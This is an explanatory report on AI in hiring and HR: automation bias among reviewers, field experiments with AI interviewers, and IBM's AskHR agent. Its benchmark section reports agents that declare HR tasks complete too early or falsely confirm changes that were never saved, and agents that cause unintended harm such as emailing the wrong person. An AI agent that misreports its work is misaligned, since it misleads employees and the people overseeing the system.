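Researchers have also found automation bias outside hiring. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a 1999 study by Skitka and colleagues in which people doing flight tasks followed automated advice they would not have given themselves and cross-checked less when the automation was present. Expertise evidently doesn't remove the problem, since dermatologists in another study became less accurate when they saw an AI's wrong answer.

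Time pressure is one cause. Wilson and colleagues gave participants four minutes, or about one minute for each qualified applicant, to match the pace of real screening. A recruiter who spends five minutes on a CV will probably notice if the software scored it low because it misread a date. With one minute, she is more likely to look for something in the CV that explains the score, and will usually find it. Staff at Veterans Affairs were in a similar position when they had a few hours and 255 characters to defend a contract.

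Many reviewers also have only the evidence that the model had, and a recruiter who sees the score alongside the CV already knows the model's conclusion. At Jobindex, recruiters could run their own searches and find people the model had ranked too low to show them. This may be why they corrected some of the model's imbalance while the participants in the experiment corrected almost none, although the two studies differ in many other ways.

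Agreeing with the software is also usually safer for a reviewer, even when objecting would be better for the employer. If they both reject a good applicant, nobody will find out that the applicant was good, but if she overrules the software and the applicant does badly in the interview, her manager may ask why she ignored the score. Overruling also takes longer if she has to write down a reason.

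Better software can make recruiters review less carefully. After a recruiter has seen 50 sensible recommendations in a row, she has little reason to read the 51st CV closely. Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* reports that recruiters with a lower-quality AI learned to work with it and improved their performance, with experienced recruiters accounting for most of the improvement. According to Kaya and Bogers, the experienced recruiters did worse than inexperienced ones when the AI was good. An employer that installs a better model should not assume that its reviewers will catch the same share of the remaining errors.

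### When reviewers overrule good advice

A reviewer who disagrees with the machine more often isn't necessarily more useful. The best field evidence comes from *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015), which studied 15 firms that hired for the same kind of low-skilled service job, similar to data entry or call-centre work. The firms introduced an online test that rated applicants green, yellow or red. Hiring managers saw the ratings but could hire anyone.

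People hired after a firm introduced the test stayed about 25% longer, which matters in a job where half of all workers who left did so within 99 days. But hires left sooner under managers who overruled the test more often, even when those managers had similar applicants to choose from. If managers had overruled the test only when they knew something it had missed, their hires should have stayed longer.

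To compare managers, Hoffman and colleagues counted one exception for each higher-rated applicant left unhired when a manager hired a lower-rated one, then divided the total by the largest number of exceptions possible. Suppose three green applicants and two lower-rated yellow applicants compete for two jobs. A manager who hires one green and one yellow makes two exceptions, because two greens were passed over for the yellow. Hiring both yellows would have made six, so the manager's exception rate is 2 ÷ 6, or 33%. The average rate was 22%.

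The firms did not record job offers, so a manager who hired a yellow applicant after every green one had declined appears in the data to have overruled the test. Hoffman and colleagues ran several checks to limit this problem. They also considered whether managers were choosing faster workers who might leave sooner, and found no sign of this at the firms that measured output. The managers were not randomly assigned to overrule the test, and the test was a questionnaire rather than a language model, but the finding seriously challenges the idea that more human discretion is always safer.

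In a European Commission experiment, reviewers resisted good advice as well as bad. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues asked 1,411 HR and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to choose one person from each of 12 pairs. The HR professionals were "hiring" for a number-adding task that the applicants had already done, and were paid according to how well one of the people they chose had performed. One AI tool ignored gender and nationality, while another used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told the professionals which tool they had, and warned those with the second that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

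The professionals followed both tools equally often. Without AI, they had somewhat favoured women. That preference disappeared with the fair tool and became a preference for men with the biased one. The fair tool did not remove their bias on nationality, and they overruled the tool partly to suit their own preferences. When a tool strongly recommended one applicant, they chose that person only about 55% of the time, and they earned no more than colleagues without AI. Most would have earned more by always following either tool, though the researchers had not tested the tools on a separate set of applicants, so that advantage may be overstated.

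Gaudeul and colleagues describe this as aversion to algorithms, the opposite of automation bias. More importantly, reviewers in both experiments did not reliably tell good recommendations from bad ones. The participants in the American experiment followed recommendations too often, and the European professionals overruled the fair tool as readily as the biased one. The Commission concludes in its summary (EU Policy Lab, 2025) that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

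### What useful review requires

The reviewer needs evidence that the machine did not supply. She could read the application and write down her own view before seeing the score, or use a work sample or a phone call. The corroboration rule in California's SB 947 is based on the same idea. A written explanation from the model is no substitute, because it comes from the same source as the recommendation.

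She also needs time to use that evidence. An employer that cannot spare ten minutes for each of 3,000 rejections (500 hours) may be able to do so for the 300 closest to the cut-off (50 hours). Reviewing only those would miss errors far below the cut-off, so the employer should add some rejections chosen at random. This seems better than giving every rejection one minute, which takes the same 50 hours and probably lets the reviewer do little more than agree with the machine.

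Permission to overrule the software is of little use if reviewers are penalized for using it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends that reviewers know they may overrule a system, and that doing so should not hurt their careers when the employer measures how many cases they clear. For example, a recruiter with a target of 60 applications an hour falls behind each time she stops to investigate one. Reviewers also need the authority to fix ordinary mistakes. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) suggests asking whether they can correct a misread CV or adjust a ranking themselves, and whether the employer logs these changes.

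That log should record how often each reviewer disagrees with the software and what happened next. A reviewer who never overrules the software may be inattentive, or the software may have made no mistakes that month. The employer can find out which by adding some qualified applicants, labelled as rejected, to the reviewer's cases. Veterans Affairs could have done the same with essential contracts. Castleman and colleagues' paired applications would provide cases of varying difficulty.

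A high rate of disagreement needs checking too, as the hiring managers showed. The employer can compare how applicants whom reviewers advanced against the software's recommendation do in later interviews with how the software's own picks do. It can also count these overrides by group, since a reviewer might be correcting the software only for people like herself. The European professionals themselves wanted guidance on when to overrule the AI, and they complained that they never learned whether their decisions had been right.

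### What remains of 200 wrongful rejections

In an invented example, 2,000 people under 40 and 2,000 older people apply, and 500 in each group are qualified. The software advances no one who is unqualified, but it wrongly rejects 200 qualified people, most of them in the older group. If reviewers catch 10% of these mistakes, 180 remain, and how the employer looks for them determines whether anyone notices.

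| | Under 40 | 40 and over |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicants | 500 | 500 |
| Wrongly rejected by the software | 40 | 160 |
| Advance before review | 460 (23%) | 340 (17%) |
| Rescued by reviewers | 4 | 16 |
| Advance after review | 464 (23.2%) | 356 (17.8%) |

The software rejects 3,200 people. At two minutes each, reading their applications takes about 107 hours, or more than five hours for each of the 20 people rescued. The reviewers would also have trouble noticing the pattern. Of the rejected applicants, 1,660 are older and 1,540 are younger, and even a reviewer who kept count might not find a split of 52% to 48% suspicious.

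The totals show a clear disparity, with an impact ratio of 0.74 before the review and 0.77 after it. Both are below the usual warning level of 0.8, and chance would very rarely produce such a gap between groups this large. Someone with the applicants' ages could calculate the ratio in a few minutes. The Jobindex study was an audit of this kind. It found that the model's ratio was about 0.70, which no recruiter working on one vacancy could have known. Kaya and Bogers also found that differences between recruiters explained only 2.7% of the variation in fairness, so Jobindex would have gained little by looking for a few biased recruiters.

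But the totals don't show which 160 older applicants were wrongly rejected, or whether any were, since the older group might have been less qualified. To find out, the employer could have someone reread 200 random rejections from each group without seeing the score. She should find about 19 mistakes among the older applicants and 5 among the younger ones. At ten minutes per application, this would take 67 hours, less than the hurried review of everybody. If she worked as the original reviewers did and caught only one mistake in ten, she would find two or three in total and might conclude that there was no problem. A sampling audit therefore needs better conditions than routine review, and these are practical because it covers fewer cases.

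Rereading would also find mistakes that affect both groups equally, which the impact ratio can't reveal. Once the employer knows the cause, it can correct the software and screen all 3,200 rejected applicants again, which could recover most of the 180 people the reviewers missed. This only helps if the employer does it before filling the jobs.

### Someone who can give reasons

Some defenders of human review would accept all these figures and still want a person to review each rejection, for reasons that don't depend entirely on how many errors the reviewer catches. Wilson and colleagues do not propose removing people, because people can adapt to unusual cases, make moral judgements and be held accountable. *Better together*, an article on the European AI Act, describes legal writers who connect human oversight with liability, fair procedure and people's right to control their own lives.

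If a rejection letter names the recruiter and says she turned the applicant down for lacking a forklift licence, an applicant who has one can send it to her. If she refuses to look at it, he can complain to her manager, and a court could later ask her to explain her decision. An applicant who receives an unsigned form email has nobody to write to. A recruiter who knows she may have to defend a decision might also read applications more carefully, although neither experiment tested this.

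The argument works only if the reason the recruiter gives is the real one. A recruiter who has followed a low score can open the CV afterwards and find a weakness in it, as she could in almost anyone's. The applicant would then argue about a missing certificate when he was actually rejected because the software marked him down for a gap in his employment. In interviews, some of the European professionals said they saw themselves as representing their employer and were not willing to challenge its guidelines. A recruiter like that may sincerely give the company's reasons as her own.

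The recruiter also can't answer for a pattern that she had no means of seeing. In the example, the manager who chose the software and its cut-off did far more to exclude the older applicants than any recruiter who approved their rejections. If only the recruiter's name is on the decisions, she may take the blame for his choice. The employer should therefore make him responsible for calculating the totals and answering for them.

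A person can also give an applicant reasons for his rejection without having approved it in advance. If he asks, a named recruiter could read his application without looking at the score, then reply with her own reasons or reverse the decision. If 5% of the 3,200 rejected applicants asked, reading their 160 applications for 20 minutes each would take her about 53 hours, half as long as a two-minute review of all 3,200. Wrongly rejected applicants who never suspect a mistake would not ask, so the employer would still need the audit to find them.

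## Interviews conducted by AI, decisions made by people: field experiments

An interview gives a recruiter evidence beyond the CV and its score, but few employers have the resources to interview every applicant. AI agents can now conduct interviews at any hour and leave the hiring decision to a recruiter, who reviews the answers. The evidence for delegating interviews is unusually strong, because researchers have tested it on real applicants and, in one study, kept following those hired after they started work.

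### An AI interviewer for call-centre jobs

For *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) worked with PSG Global Solutions, a recruitment company that hires customer service staff in the Philippines for American and European firms. Between March and June 2025, PSG received 70,884 applications, of which 67,056 were eligible. It randomly assigned 40,103 of these to an AI voice agent and 13,557 to a human recruiter. The remaining 13,396 applicants could choose between the two.

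The agent and the recruiters followed the same guide, which covered up to 14 topics such as work experience, pay and shift work. Both could ask follow-up questions. At the start of each call, the agent told applicants that it was an AI and that a person would make the decision. Applicants then took a test of English and reasoning. A recruiter reviewed the interview and the test results before deciding whether to make an offer.

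| Outcome, as a share of all applications | Human interviewer | AI interviewer | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Received an offer | 8.70% | 9.73% | 12% |
| Started the job | 5.63% | 6.62% | 18% |
| Still employed a month later | 4.62% | 5.42% | 17% |

For every 1,000 applications, the AI interviews led to about ten more offers and eight more people still employed after a month. Gaps this large would arise by chance in fewer than one in a thousand experiments. Only 13% of PSG's own recruiters had predicted higher retention with the AI, while 48% had predicted lower retention.

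The AI interviews produced more hires, and about 82% of the people who started work in each group were still there a month later. This is a good result for PSG, since a company that makes more offers might expect to hire weaker people. Jabarian and Henkel (2026), in a revised version of *Voice AI in Firms*, add that the people hired after AI interviews were no less productive.

The AI group did better even though 5% of its interviews ended because the applicant refused to talk to an AI, and another 7% because the system failed. Jabarian and Henkel kept these applicants in the AI group, so the results reflect what an employer would get with refusals and failures included.

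### Why the AI interviews led to more offers

The AI interviews covered a median of nine topics, against five for the human ones. Recruiters ended about a quarter of their interviews early because the applicant failed to meet some requirement, while the agent did so in about 7%. A recruiter who ends an interview early has in effect rejected the applicant before he has finished gathering information. For example, if an applicant says she lives two hours from the office and the recruiter ends the call, he may be right to do so, but he won't learn that she has three years' experience and is moving closer next month.

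PSG also had 131 recruiters, who presumably differed in what they asked and how patiently they listened. In the 2026 version of their paper, Jabarian and Henkel attribute much of the agent's advantage to being consistent across interviews while adapting its follow-up questions to each applicant. Consistency makes interviews easier to compare. A second person can also use the recording and transcript to check what an applicant said, although PSG recorded its human interviews too.

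Using AI also separated interviewing from reviewing, since recruiters in the human group reviewed interviews they had conducted themselves, while those in the AI group reviewed conversations they had taken no part in. Some of the gain might come from this separation, because a recruiter who found an applicant tiresome on the phone may judge her answers more harshly. PSG could test this by having one recruiter conduct the interview and another make the decision. If offers rose by a similar amount, the company could get much of the benefit without AI.

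However, recruiters seem to take longer when they review an interview they didn't conduct. Among remote applicants whom PSG eventually hired, the median time from interview to offer was 6.7 days after an AI interview and 2.6 days after a human one. This delay was longer than the time saved by interviewing sooner. The financial savings were also small. Jabarian and Henkel estimate that a human interview costs about $2.48 in a low-wage country like the Philippines and an AI interview between $1.30 and $3.03, plus $10,000 to set up the system. At the lowest price, the employer would break even after about 8,500 interviews, and at the highest it never would. The estimate excludes the extra time recruiters may need for review.

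Google Cloud's research programme helped fund the study, and Jabarian took an unpaid advisory post at PSG after it ended. PSG had no role in the analysis, and Jabarian and Henkel registered their plans in advance. A more important limit is that the results come from entry-level jobs in one industry and country. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI recruitment research, gives the same reason for caution about applying them elsewhere.

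### Choosing finalists for programming jobs

*Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment* (Aka, Palikot and colleagues, 2025) examines recruitment for jobs that require technical skills. The AI interviewer, from the recruitment platform micro1, talks with applicants for 30 to 40 minutes and sets programmers a short coding task, then rates each skill on a four-point scale from "Not Familiar" to "Senior".

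In the first experiment, 4,323 people applied for four kinds of engineering job and 1,108 completed the AI interview. Aka and colleagues randomly divided these 1,108 between two groups of recruiters. Both groups saw each applicant's CV and a score for how well it matched the job, and one group also saw a report on the AI interview. Each group drew up a shortlist, and hiring managers interviewed the finalists without knowing which group had chosen them. About 46% of the finalists chosen with the report passed, compared with 29% of those chosen without it.

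All the applicants in this comparison had completed the AI interview, so the difference can't come from who was willing to take it. The estimated gain is 17.5 percentage points, but with only 140 finalists, the data are compatible with anything from about 1 point to 34.

The second experiment tested the AI interview as part of an ordinary hiring process. Aka and colleagues randomly divided 34,493 applicants for a junior programming job as soon as they applied. They invited 25,536 to an AI interview and sent the other 8,957 straight to recruiters, who had only their CVs and CV scores. Recruiters chose 35 finalists from each group. The manager's interview was passed by 19 finalists from the AI group and 12 from the other group.

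The 20-point gain comes from a difference of seven people, and chance alone could produce a gap that large about 15% of the time. The recruiters with AI reports were also choosing from people motivated enough to complete a long interview. The two experiments support each other, but the first is better evidence that the report itself helped.

One likely reason is that the interview tested what applicants claimed. In the second experiment, the agent rated about 21% of those who completed the interview "Not Familiar" with a required skill they had listed on their CV. An independent programmer checked ratings from 60 of the transcripts and agreed with the agent on 96% of those ratings. In the seven disagreements, the agent had given the higher rating. This is good evidence that the agent scored the transcripts sensibly, but the programmer could not tell from a transcript whether a nervous applicant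 knew more than she managed to say.

The AI's report seems to be most useful for junior jobs, where CVs contain less evidence. Aka and colleagues used past records from the platform to test how well a statistical model could predict who would pass the manager's interview. Given one junior candidate who had passed and one who had failed, a model using the CV score and background data ranked the successful one higher 62% of the time. Adding the AI's ratings raised this to 79%. For other jobs, adding them raised the figure from 78% to 86%.

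Two of the four authors are affiliated with micro1, which keeps its prompts secret. micro1's *Quantifying the benefits of AI assisted recruitment* presents the result as an improvement of nearly a fifth in hiring accuracy. But the experiments measured whether applicants passed another interview, not whether they did the job well. PSG's experiment is more convincing on this point because it followed people into work.

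### Applicants who prefer the AI, and applicants who leave

When PSG let applicants choose their interviewer, 78% of those who made a choice picked the AI, probably in large part because it could interview them immediately. Remote applicants who didn't choose in time also got a call from the agent, which explained how it worked and asked them to decide. The share choosing the AI was 82% among remote applicants and 69% among in-person applicants, who were asked by a recruiter. Applicants who picked the AI had slightly lower test scores, so an employer that offers a choice should not assume that the two groups are equally qualified.

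Women made up 60% of PSG's applicants. In a survey after the interview, 3.3% of respondents in the AI group said they had felt discriminated against because of their gender, compared with 6.0% in the human group. Only 14% of the people PSG invited completed the survey, and the difference amounts to about ten people in the human group. The survey also measured how applicants felt, which does not show whether men and women had equal chances of an offer.

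In *A Brave New World of Hiring*, Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026) found that applicants reacted much less favourably to another kind of automated interview, in which they recorded answers to five fixed questions. The researchers advertised real technology jobs in the United States and randomly assigned 3,296 applicants to a recorded interview, a live video interview with a person, or no interview. Applicants in the last group only had to click a link to confirm their interest. The continuation rate was 85% in that group, 68% for the live interview and 40% for the recorded one.

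Strong applicants also dropped out. Among those with CV scores in the top quarter, 89% continued when there was no interview, 70% when it was live and 40% when it was recorded. The live figure is rough because the whole live-interview group had only 94 people. Women were about five percentage points less likely than men to complete the recorded interview, but were equally likely to confirm their interest when there was no interview.

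Applicants seem to have objected more to the recording than to the AI. Avery and colleagues told some of them that AI would assess their answers and others that people would. Completion was three points lower with AI, a difference that could be due to chance. In a separate experiment, 606 people with suitable skills imagined being invited to either a recorded or a live interview. They guessed that the employer had invited 35% of applicants to the recorded interview and 21% to the live one, and they considered the recorded one less fair. Their guess makes sense, because an employer that can interview people at almost no cost has less reason to be selective. *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (2026), a survey experiment with 1,919 job seekers, found that people who saw an employer's use of AI as less legitimate were more inclined to withdraw.

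These results may not apply to an agent that holds a conversation. Still, in Aka and colleagues' second experiment, 75% of the applicants invited to an AI interview didn't complete it. Some would also have dropped out of a human interview of the same length, but the experiment doesn't show how many. Those who completed the AI interview spent a total of about 4,170 hours on it, while the employer saved an estimated 78 hours of recruiters' time. Applicants therefore spent about 53 unpaid hours for each hour the employer saved. An employer could reduce this burden by using a ten-minute interview like PSG's, or by inviting only people who meet the basic requirements.

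### Accents, disabilities and answers written by AI

An average gain can hide harm to a small group. Suppose 1% of PSG's applicants had a stammer and the agent interrupted them so often that none received an offer. The AI group's overall offer rate would fall by only about 0.1 percentage points, and the AI would still appear to do better than the recruiters. To detect the problem, PSG would have to compare results separately for people with speech impairments and for people with different accents. Jabarian and Henkel name accents and varied speaking rates as challenges for voice agents. They also note that the Philippine accent is close to a typical American one, so the system may have understood their applicants more easily than it would many people elsewhere.

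If the agent mishears an answer, a recruiter who reads only the transcript will judge the applicant on words she never said. PSG's recruiters also had the audio, so they could catch these errors if they listened. Bartelds, Bianchi and Zou (2026), in *Real-Time Voice AI Hears but Does Not Listen*, tested four commercial voice systems and found that they acted on what people said but missed how they said it. If an applicant says "night shifts are fine" after a long, unhappy pause, a human interviewer would probably ask again. Employers should offer a human or written interview to anyone who needs one, such as a deaf applicant, without making her explain why to the agent first.

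Applicants can also use AI to answer. The platform in Avery and colleagues' experiment gave them a minute to practise each question and two minutes to respond, and its AI tool assessed only the transcript. An applicant could therefore read out a chatbot's answer and be scored on it. Follow-up questions about details make this harder, but a chatbot that can hear the interview could answer those too. A later conversation in person would be a better check for the few applicants who get that far.

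### When the interviewer also scores the answers

PSG's agent gathered information and left the scoring to recruiters. When recruiters conducted the interviews themselves, a one-standard-deviation increase in the score they gave was associated with a rise of about nine percentage points in the chance of an offer. When the AI conducted the interviews, the rise was only about four points, and recruiters relied more on the English test. They may have given the AI interviews too little weight, but they did not simply accept whatever the agent produced.

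The agent in Aka and colleagues' experiments also rated the applicants. In the second experiment, the platform gave a "pass" label to 287 of the roughly 6,400 people who completed the interview. A pass required good skill ratings, at least two years' experience and a high enough score from the automated system that supervised the interview. Recruiters could choose anyone, but they focused on those who had passed and seldom opened the video or transcript. They chose 35 finalists from the leading candidates. For most of the roughly 6,100 people who did not pass, the platform's label was in effect the decision.

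Employers will be tempted to add such a score because AI interviews create so much material to review. Listening to 1,000 interviews of PSG's median length would take 160 hours. PSG's recruiters were already taking longer to make offers after AI interviews, and a score would be an easy way to clear the backlog.

A study by Avery and colleagues also supports having the AI do the scoring. They had a commercial AI tool and professional recruiters score 1,019 recorded interviews by the same criteria. The AI's scores were generally at least twice as good at predicting applicants' employment and seniority a year later. The recruiters' scores varied with the time of day and depended heavily on the first answer. On shortlists based on the AI's scores, the share of women was over 10 percentage points higher and the share of people from under-represented racial minorities was over 7 points higher.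 If these results hold up, requiring a recruiter to score every interview could make hiring less accurate and less diverse.

But getting a job is an imperfect measure of ability, especially here. More than 60% of Fortune 100 companies used the same interview platform. If some of the applicants' later employers relied on its AI tool, the tool's scores would predict who got hired partly because they influenced the decision, an advantage the recruiters' scores didn't have. Job performance would be a better measure. PSG could give some recruiters only the interview, give others the interview and an AI score, and let the score alone decide a third group of cases, then compare how well the people hired in each group did their jobs.

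An employer that already uses scores can log whether recruiters open the interview before they reject someone. This is an easier way to find out whether recruiters are making the decisions or just following the scores.

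## Answering and acting on employees' requests: IBM's AskHR

When new employees at the technology company IBM have questions for HR, such as how much leave they get or where to find their payslips, they first ask a software agent called AskHR. IBM reported about 270,300 employees in its 2024 annual report. AskHR is one of the best-documented systems of its kind, but nearly all the figures come from IBM, which sells the software AskHR runs on. News coverage, such as an overview of AI in HR by AI News (2025), mostly repeats these figures.

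### What AskHR does

According to IBM's *Transforming HR support with agentic AI*, a language model identifies what an employee wants and sends the request to the right part of HR, such as benefits or payroll. AskHR then either writes an answer or starts one of about 80 automated tasks. It can issue a letter confirming someone's employment or submit a holiday request, and managers can use it to change an employee's pay or move someone to another team.

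In this design the model mainly has to recognise the request. When a manager asks to transfer someone, the model picks the transfer task, and ordinary software presumably carries out the steps in a fixed order. The model can still pick the wrong task, but it has little room to invent a procedure. According to IBM's *AskHR*, the company began using several agents together for more complex requests in 2025. This probably leaves more for the models to decide.

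IBM also simplified its rules before automating them. Nickle LaMoreaux, the company's head of HR, explains in IBM's *Embracing the future of HR by becoming an AI-first enterprise* that staff first had to show why a process needed to exist. The company merged more than 25 types of leave into one and dropped a special policy for employees competing in the Olympics. Some of the time saved may therefore come from simpler rules, which any employer could adopt without AI.

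The clearest gains are in routine paperwork. According to HRM Asia's *IBM CHRO*, LaMoreaux told a 2025 conference that employment letters, which used to take up to two days, now take about 30 seconds. The same report says AskHR handles 80,000 employee transfers a year and is nearly error-free. It's hard to judge that claim without an error count, since even a 1% error rate would affect 800 transfers a year.

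### What IBM's 94% measures

IBM's best-known figure is that AskHR "contained" 94% of more than 11.5 million interactions in 2024, meaning it sent only 6% to a person. But an employee who believes a wrong answer or gives up also counts as contained.

The share also depends on what IBM counts. The company reports about 2.1 million conversations a year, so its 11.5 million interactions average roughly 5.5 per conversation. Six percent of those interactions is 690,000, and if each came from a different conversation, a person became involved in about a third of all conversations. Other accounts apply the 94% only to common questions or routine tasks, which would leave out the hardest requests.

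Employees left 55,100 pieces of feedback in 2024, or about one for every 209 interactions, so feedback alone would miss most errors. IBM would learn more by taking 500 contained conversations at random, checking the answers against its policies, and counting how many of the employees had to ask again within a week.

### When employees could not reach a person

Hardly anyone used AskHR when IBM introduced it in 2017, because employees could still phone, email or visit HR. In 2018, IBM shut down the HR phone number and email address and ended dedicated HR support for 21,000 first-line managers, both overnight. Satisfaction with HR fell from +19 to −35 (Burleigh, 2024, *The CHRO of IBM reveals what went wrong*).

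IBM describes the measure as a customer satisfaction score in one account and a net promoter score in another. A net promoter score is the percentage of people who would strongly recommend a service minus the percentage who rate it poorly. If 20% would strongly recommend it and 55% rated it poorly, the score would be −35. The score doesn't show what happened to employees who had an urgent problem that year, such as a missing salary payment, and couldn't reach anyone.

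IBM now puts the score at +74. It credits the recovery to immediate help with routine tasks, the addition of generative AI, and changes that let managers reach a human expert faster. The score doesn't show how much each contributed. The company also reorganised its experts by type of problem instead of by HR department, so a manager who asks AskHR about a struggling employee may now reach someone who specialises in learning plans. People still handle misconduct and low performance, which can lead to discipline or dismissal.

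LaMoreaux now advises other employers to automate one small source of frustration, make it work well and then expand. She also warns that not every company's culture would have survived a score of −35.

### The effect on HR jobs

IBM says AskHR helped it cut the HR department's operating costs by 40% over four years. In May 2025, IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, told The Wall Street Journal that AI had replaced the work of "a couple hundred" HR workers, as quoted in Slashdot's *IBM CEO Says AI Has Replaced Hundreds of Workers*. IBM's total employment rose because it hired more programmers and salespeople, according to *IBM Replaced Hundreds of HR Workers With AI, According to Its CEO* (Shibu, 2025).

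A much larger figure, 7,800 jobs, comes from remarks Krishna made in 2023 about roles AI could replace. Fortune (2023) reported that he later said IBM would not eliminate those jobs but would leave them unfilled for five years as people left.

The remaining HR work has also changed. According to Fore (2026), in *IBM is tripling the number of Gen Z entry-level jobs*, IBM is tripling its entry-level hiring, and its HR staff will spend more time stepping in when chatbots need help. PYMNTS's *IBM to Triple Entry-Level Hiring as AI Rewrites Junior Roles* adds that junior staff correct the chatbots' output. LaMoreaux says she needs more entry-level HR staff than she did before AskHR. Any comparison of AskHR's cost with that of the help desk it replaced should include their wages.

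### Sorting requests by what is at stake

Employees send the same agent requests that carry very different risks.

| Request | A possible error | How the employee finds out | A reasonable arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave balance | The agent gives last year's figure | Her next leave request shows another number | The agent answers alone |
| Employment letter | The letter gives the wrong salary | She reads it | The agent issues it alone, using the payroll record |
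| New bank details | A thief redirects her salary | Payday, when the money has gone | HR confirms through a phone number already on file |
| Pay correction | The agent corrects one month of three | She checks the calculation herself | Payroll software calculates and a person approves large sums |
| Disability accommodation | The agent treats it as an ordinary request | She may assume her employer has refused | A person works out a solution with her |
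| Harassment report | The agent quotes the policy and ends the chat | She may never learn that nobody read it | The agent sends it to a trained person at once |

The agent also has to recognise what kind of request it has received. Under US law, an employee who needs a change at work because of a medical condition can ask in plain English, without mentioning the law or the word "accommodation". "I need a new chair because I can't sit for more than an hour with my back" may be such a request. An agent that treats it as a purchase might refuse because the chair costs $50 more than the limit, even though the employer was legally required to discuss what the employee needs.

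Harassment reports are a good reason not to judge an HR team by its containment rate. If the agent answers a report with only a link to the policy, the rate improves even though the employee got no help. An employer's liability for harassment between colleagues can also depend on whether it knew about it. A company that directs employees to an agent will find it hard to argue that it didn't know about a report because no person had read it.

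### One parental-leave request

Suppose a company gives parents 16 weeks of leave after a year's service, ten at full pay and six at half pay. An employee who earns $1,500 a week joined on 1 April 2025 and asks for leave from 4 May 2026. (The policy and figures are invented.)

| Step | Where a clear rule applies | Where someone must use judgement | Risk of fraud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eligibility | She has more than a year's service | Whether earlier months as an agency temp count | Low |
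| Dates | 16 weeks from 4 May end on 23 August | Whether she can split the leave into two parts | Low |
| Pay | Ten weeks at $1,500 and six at $750 | How to treat a bonus or irregular overtime | High if someone changes her bank account |
| Approval | She qualifies, so the company must grant the leave | How her team will cover her work | Low |
| Later correction | The dates move if the baby comes early | What to do if she or the baby is seriously ill | High, because she is away from work |

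The eligibility rule is simple only if the agent has the right policy. *CAGE-1* (2026), a proposed set of checks for workplace agents, would test whether an HR agent finds the current policy and considers the employee's location, type of employment and union status. The law where the employee works may also entitle her to more than the company's policy does.

Her leave pay is 10 × $1,500 + 6 × $750 = $19,500. Real payroll is harder because it has caps, thresholds and rules that differ between jurisdictions. *Evaluating Semantic and Syntactic Understanding in Large Language Models for Payroll Systems* (2026) treats payroll as a natural stress test for these reasons, and because others must be able to verify each result. An employer can avoid much of the risk by having the agent enter the dates and the payroll software do the arithmetic.

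Requiring her manager's prior approval would add little. She meets the conditions, so rejecting her request would deny her leave she is entitled to. Her manager does need to know the dates, and he should have a say if she wants to split the leave in a way the policy doesn't guarantee.

Suppose the baby arrives early and her leave starts on 27 April. She will return on 17 August instead of 24 August, and her full pay should end a week sooner. If the agent changes the leave record but not the payroll record, the company will pay her $750 too much in the week of 6 July and $750 too little in the week she returns. The errors cancel out, so a check of the yearly total would miss them. But if someone spots only the July overpayment and deducts it, she ends up $750 short.

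A thief would be most interested in her bank details. While she is on leave and may not be reading the work emails that would alert her, he could write to the agent that she has changed banks. Four weeks of full pay would give him $6,000. As with a supplier's bank details, someone should confirm the change with her through another channel before it takes effect.

### How reliably agents do HR work

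The most relevant public test is *EnterpriseOps-Gym* (Malay, Nayak and colleagues, 2026), led by researchers at the business software company ServiceNow. It has 1,150 tasks in eight areas, including HR, which models carry out in simulated workplace systems with 512 tools, such as functions for finding an employee or updating a case. A model completed a task only if every check of the final records showed that it had achieved the goal, followed company policy and left no broken records or unwanted changes. The best model, Claude Opus 4.5, completed 37.4% of all tasks and 32.1% of those in HR.

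Newer models do better but are still far from reliable. In July 2026 the testing company Artificial Analysis reran 1,117 of the tasks for *EnterpriseOps-Gym-AA* (2026), and Claude Fable 5 came first with 51%. HR was the hardest area, with a 26% success rate that is probably an average across models. Claude Fable 5 still led with 51.1% in a later version of the leaderboard, Artificial Analysis' *EnterpriseOps-Gym-AA Benchmark*, which includes GPT-6.2 Astra.

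The models often completed part of a task. Claude Fable 5 passed 79% of the individual checks, but failing any one check meant failing the whole task. This standard is strict but reasonable for HR, where a half-finished change can be worse than none, as with the leave dates and payroll.

Malay and colleagues read failed attempts and found several recurring errors. Models created records without first looking up the information they needed. In one HR task, a model skipped the list of categories and created a topic that belonged to none of them. Models also used identifiers they had not verified, left out follow-up steps that the policy required, and reported tasks as complete too early. They performed worst on rules about permissions and procedures.

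The models also did poorly on the thirty tasks that were impossible, for example because the request broke a policy or involved an inactive user. The best model declined these tasks without causing unwanted changes only 53.9% of the time. Thirty tasks are too few for a precise estimate, but a model that declines only about half of such requests should not be the only safeguard.

A false report of success can do more harm than an obvious failure. *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (2026) includes a task in which the HR system rejects a change and the agent has to tell the user that the change wasn't recorded. If an agent says a leave request has gone through when it hasn't, the employee has no reason to try again before the deadline. The HR system should send the confirmation itself, and only after it has saved the change.

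Agents do much better on simpler office tasks. *WorkBench Revisited* (2026) covers 690 tasks, on which GPT-4 scored 43% in 2024 and Claude Fable 5 scored 98% in June 2026. The share of tasks in which the agent did unintended harm, such as emailing the wrong person, fell from 26% to 1.9%. Malay and colleagues report that WorkBench tasks take about two steps on average, compared with nine in their own test. The same model can therefore do very well on short tasks and still fail half of the long ones.

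Written procedures help with the longer tasks. When Malay and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a human expert's plan for each HR task, its success rate rose from 21.6% to 56.5%. An employer's general procedures would probably help less, because the experts wrote each plan for that exact task. Still, the result supports IBM's approach of preparing about 80 common tasks in advance. The benchmark's designers chose difficult tasks, so its low scores are not an estimate of AskHR's error rate.

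### Who answers for wrong advice

The nearest well-known ruling concerns a customer, not an employee. After his grandmother died in 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot told him he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduction within 90 days. It also linked to another page on the site that ruled out claims after travel, and the airline refused to pay.

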